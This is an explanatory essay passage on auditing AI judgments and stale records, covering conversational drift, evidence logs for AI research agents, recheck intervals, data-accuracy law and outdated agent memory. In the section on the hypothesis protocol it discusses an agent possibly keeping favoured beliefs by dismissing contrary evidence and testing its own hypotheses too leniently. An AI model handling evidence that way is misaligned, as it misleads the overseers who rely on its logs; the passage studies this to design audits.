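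One conversation also contains too little data to show a gradual decline. In Şenol's simulations, even a monitor told which answers were right could reliably detect a fall within a single 100-turn conversation only if it was at least about 50 percentage points. Combining six conversations lowered this threshold to about 20 points, and combining 18 lowered it to about 10. All the models tested were fairly weak by current standards. Şenol left out a stronger one, Gemma 4 31B, because the questions were too easy for it, so the collapse may come much later in the best models, or not at all.

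Asking an assistant to "look at this again with fresh eyes" is a poor substitute for rechecking its judgment in a new conversation. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) had simulated users argue for a wrong answer, then tried several ways of undoing the effect across 14 combinations of seven small open models and two question sets. A retraction from the user, a system message warning about the earlier claims, and a request that the model verify its answer each restored normal behaviour in only two or three combinations. Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary worked in 11. Deleting the conversation worked in all 14, as expected, because nothing remained to influence the model.

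The copy should also see the original documents. Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 compare pairs of answers. When the models extracted the evidence first and judged from that extract alone, they agreed with human preferences 4 to 6 percentage points less often than when they did both in one step. Their verdicts also depended more on which answer came first. An extract can leave out the detail that would have changed the verdict, particularly if the system that wrote it had already reached a verdict.

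Even with the original documents, a fresh copy of the system can judge only what is in the file. If the file contains only an old label, the copy's agreement provides no more evidence than another review of the same database entry.

### Recording the evidence for each change

Comparisons can show that something is wrong with a judgment, but not where the reasoning failed. For that, it helps to have a record of what the system believed at each stage and why. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built such a record for AI agents that do research. Their Hypothesis Evolution Protocol works as follows:

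1. The agent proposes a hypothesis, gives the probability that it is true, and explains the figure.
2. After each test, it attaches the result to the hypothesis and gives a new probability.
3. For computed results, the software accepts the new probability only if the agent certifies that the evidence is trustworthy. Otherwise, it records the evidence and leaves the probability as it was.
4. The agent can declare a hypothesis supported only at 80% or more, and refuted only at 20% or less. It can also shelve a hypothesis that it cannot test further.

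Nobody can delete or overwrite an entry. A reader can see, for example, that the agent gave one hypothesis a 35% chance, attached a piece of contrary evidence, lowered the figure to 16% and rejected the hypothesis.

Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the protocol with GPT-5.5 on three questions about which crystal structures a simulation would favour, and why. An ordinary planning agent with the same model and tools spent 83% of its steps on tests and never explicitly revised a belief. With the protocol, the agent regularly revised its beliefs, and its confidence in some hypotheses ended on the other side of 50%. Its confidence in one rose from 45% to 83%, and in another it fell from 58% to 18%.

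But every hypothesis that started with a probability above 70% ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that the agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or may have tested its high-probability hypotheses too leniently.

Some evidence supports the kinder explanation. Hypotheses that the agent merged from earlier ones started at 81% on average, compared with 35% for entirely new ones, and the software allowed a merger only if the earlier hypotheses already had evidence or a verdict. High starting figures therefore often reflected work the agent had already done. But if hypotheses that start at 75% always finish at 80% or more, their rise is predictable, and a rational agent's beliefs should not rise predictably. Either the agent gave good ideas too low a starting probability or its tests were too easy to pass, and we can't tell which from the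 probabilities alone.

The severity of the tests would help to distinguish the two. Suppose a hypothesis starts at 75%, and compare two possible tests:

| | Chance of a favourable result if the hypothesis is true | The same chance if it is false | Belief after a favourable result | Belief after an unfavourable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 90% | 80% | 77% | 60% |
| Severe test | 90% | 10% | 96% | 25% |

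No result of the easy test can bring the probability of the hypothesis below 60%. If the hypotheses the agent favours have mostly faced tests like this, their survival is little evidence for them. The protocol could require the agent to estimate both chances before running a test, so that it could not decide afterwards what the result meant.

Researchers could test this more directly by giving the agent plausible hypotheses they knew to be false, with arguments for rating them highly, and seeing how many it rejected. They could also have a second agent, which had not seen the original probabilities, choose the tests and interpret the results. If the second agent rejected many of the hypotheses the first had rated highly, and further tests confirmed that it was right, entrenchment would be the better explanation.

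The protocol's main weakness is that the agent judges whether its own evidence is trustworthy. It could keep a belief by dismissing every contrary result as untrustworthy, without breaking any rule. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest adding automatic checks or an independent auditor. The auditor could start with the evidence the agent set aside, which is kept in the log. If most of it counted against beliefs the agent favoured, that would suggest the agent was dismissing evidence to protect them.

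A log also omits any evidence that the agent doesn't link to a hypothesis. In one run with the older GPT-4.1, the agent proposed three hypotheses and ran its calculations, but never connected the results to any of the hypotheses.

### How often to recheck a record

All the checks so far examine how a system handles evidence it already has. For a stored record, someone must also look for new evidence, and how often they should look depends on how much effort it takes and how much harm an error does.

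Suppose a check costs c, the chance that the record becomes wrong is r per year, and a wrong record causes a loss of L per year until somebody corrects it. If checks are T years apart, they cost c/T per year. Just after a check, the chance that the record is wrong is zero, and by the next one it has grown to about rT. On average it is rT/2, so the expected loss is rLT/2 per year. The total is:

yearly cost = c/T + rLT/2

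Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where the two effects cancel, which means that c/T² = rL/2. Solving for T gives:

T = √(2c/(rL))

With c = 1, r = 0.03 and L = 100, T is 0.82 years, or about ten months. Missing the ideal interval by a little hardly matters, but missing it by a lot does:

| Time between checks | Cost of checks per year | Expected loss per year | Total |
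|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12.0 | 0.1 | 12.1 |
| 10 months | 1.2 | 1.25 | 2.45 |
| 1 year | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 years | 0.2 | 7.5 | 7.7 |

Because of the square root, a record that goes out of date four times as fast needs checking only twice as often. The formula is accurate only if rT is small, so that the chance of an error grows almost in proportion to time. At the best interval, rT is small enough, at about 2%. At five years it is 15%, and the exact loss is about 7.1 rather than 7.5. The formula also requires that every check finds the truth.

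Most organisations don't know r, the rate at which their records become wrong, but they can estimate it by rechecking a random sample. If 30 of 500 records have become wrong in the two years since their last check, r is about 3% per year. Rechecking also shows the true state of the sampled records, which comparing the system's answers with each other cannot do.

The formula suits records that do steady harm while they are wrong, such as an outdated address that keeps sending letters astray. Where the harm comes from a single use, the check should come just before that use, provided that:

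chance that the record is out of date × harm from acting on it > cost of the check

If a mistake is 100,000 times as bad as the effort of a check, a record that goes out of date at 3% per year is worth checking again about three hours after the last check. For a decision as serious as a military strike, this means checking the record again every time. The rule also has to be binding, since commanders bypassed the warnings about the age of the records before the Minab strike.

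### Age limits in law

Some laws set a fixed age limit on reported information. In the United States, credit reporting companies generally have to leave out bankruptcies after ten years and civil judgments and arrests after seven, according to the US Code on GovInfo. The same section, reproduced by FindLaw, sets a seven-year limit for unpaid debts sent to collection and "any other adverse item of information" except criminal convictions.

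These limits apply even to true information. A bankruptcy from eleven years ago did happen, but it may no longer be much help in predicting whether the person will repay a loan. Like the expiry of Meta's strikes, the limits spare people from having to prove that they have changed. The method is crude because it discards some information that would still be useful and allows a six-year-old entry to remain even if it stopped being relevant long ago.

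The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, and the UK's version of it require personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". Organisations must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. This accuracy principle sets no maximum age for data. What is reasonable depends on the purpose of the data, much as the re-check formula depends on r and L. This is more sensible than a single limit for everything, but harder to enforce, because an organisation that never checks can argue that checking was unnecessary.

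The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, also recommends keeping a note of any challenge to the accuracy of personal data. Such a note could prompt a recheck before the next scheduled one. A change of owner, a returned letter or a mismatch with a fresh copy of the data is also a good reason to recheck.

### Following a correction to every copy

Correcting one record doesn't help much if the old version remains elsewhere. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, an organisation that corrects data at a person's request must tell the others it disclosed the data to. But Thomas Helbing's *Accuracy (Article 5(1)(d) GDPR)*, a legal commentary, notes that the wording does not cover corrections an organisation makes on its own initiative, which include those that result from regular rechecks. Helbing argues that the principles of accuracy and fairness still require reasonable efforts to inform the recipients,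 at least if the data matters to the person.

A single system can also keep old versions of a fact. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested searches of an AI agent's memory, using facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Searching by similarity ranked an outdated version first for 53% of questions, because the old and new statements matched the question about equally well. Sorting the two best matches by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time, but for 97% of questions the top five results still included both the current version and an old one.

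Leaving old versions of a statement in the results can make a system's answers much less accurate. Murshed compared two methods that put the same statement first for every question, one of which also left old versions in the results. When the results did not show dates, the accuracy of the final answers differed by 30 percentage points for one model and 66 for another. Checking only the first result would have rated the two methods as equal.

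Overwriting the old version avoids this, but the software has to recognise that two statements are about the same fact. A method that matched full names found the current version 97% of the time, but only 17% when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". Overwriting also erases the history an investigator may need.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, keep the history and link each record to whatever depends on it. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the system marks the old address as superseded. It marks a claim based on the address as needing verification, and a decision based on that claim as only of historical interest. Unrelated memories stay active, even if their wording is similar. The idea comes from the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s, programs that recorded the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew it when those reasons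 no longer held.

On 300 test questions, the system made 3 errors when it spread changes this way and 11 when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues also supplied the links between the old records themselves, and they acknowledge that working out such links from ordinary text remains to be done. In a real archive, it would be safer to record the links when making each judgment, because ten years later nobody may remember which decisions relied on it.
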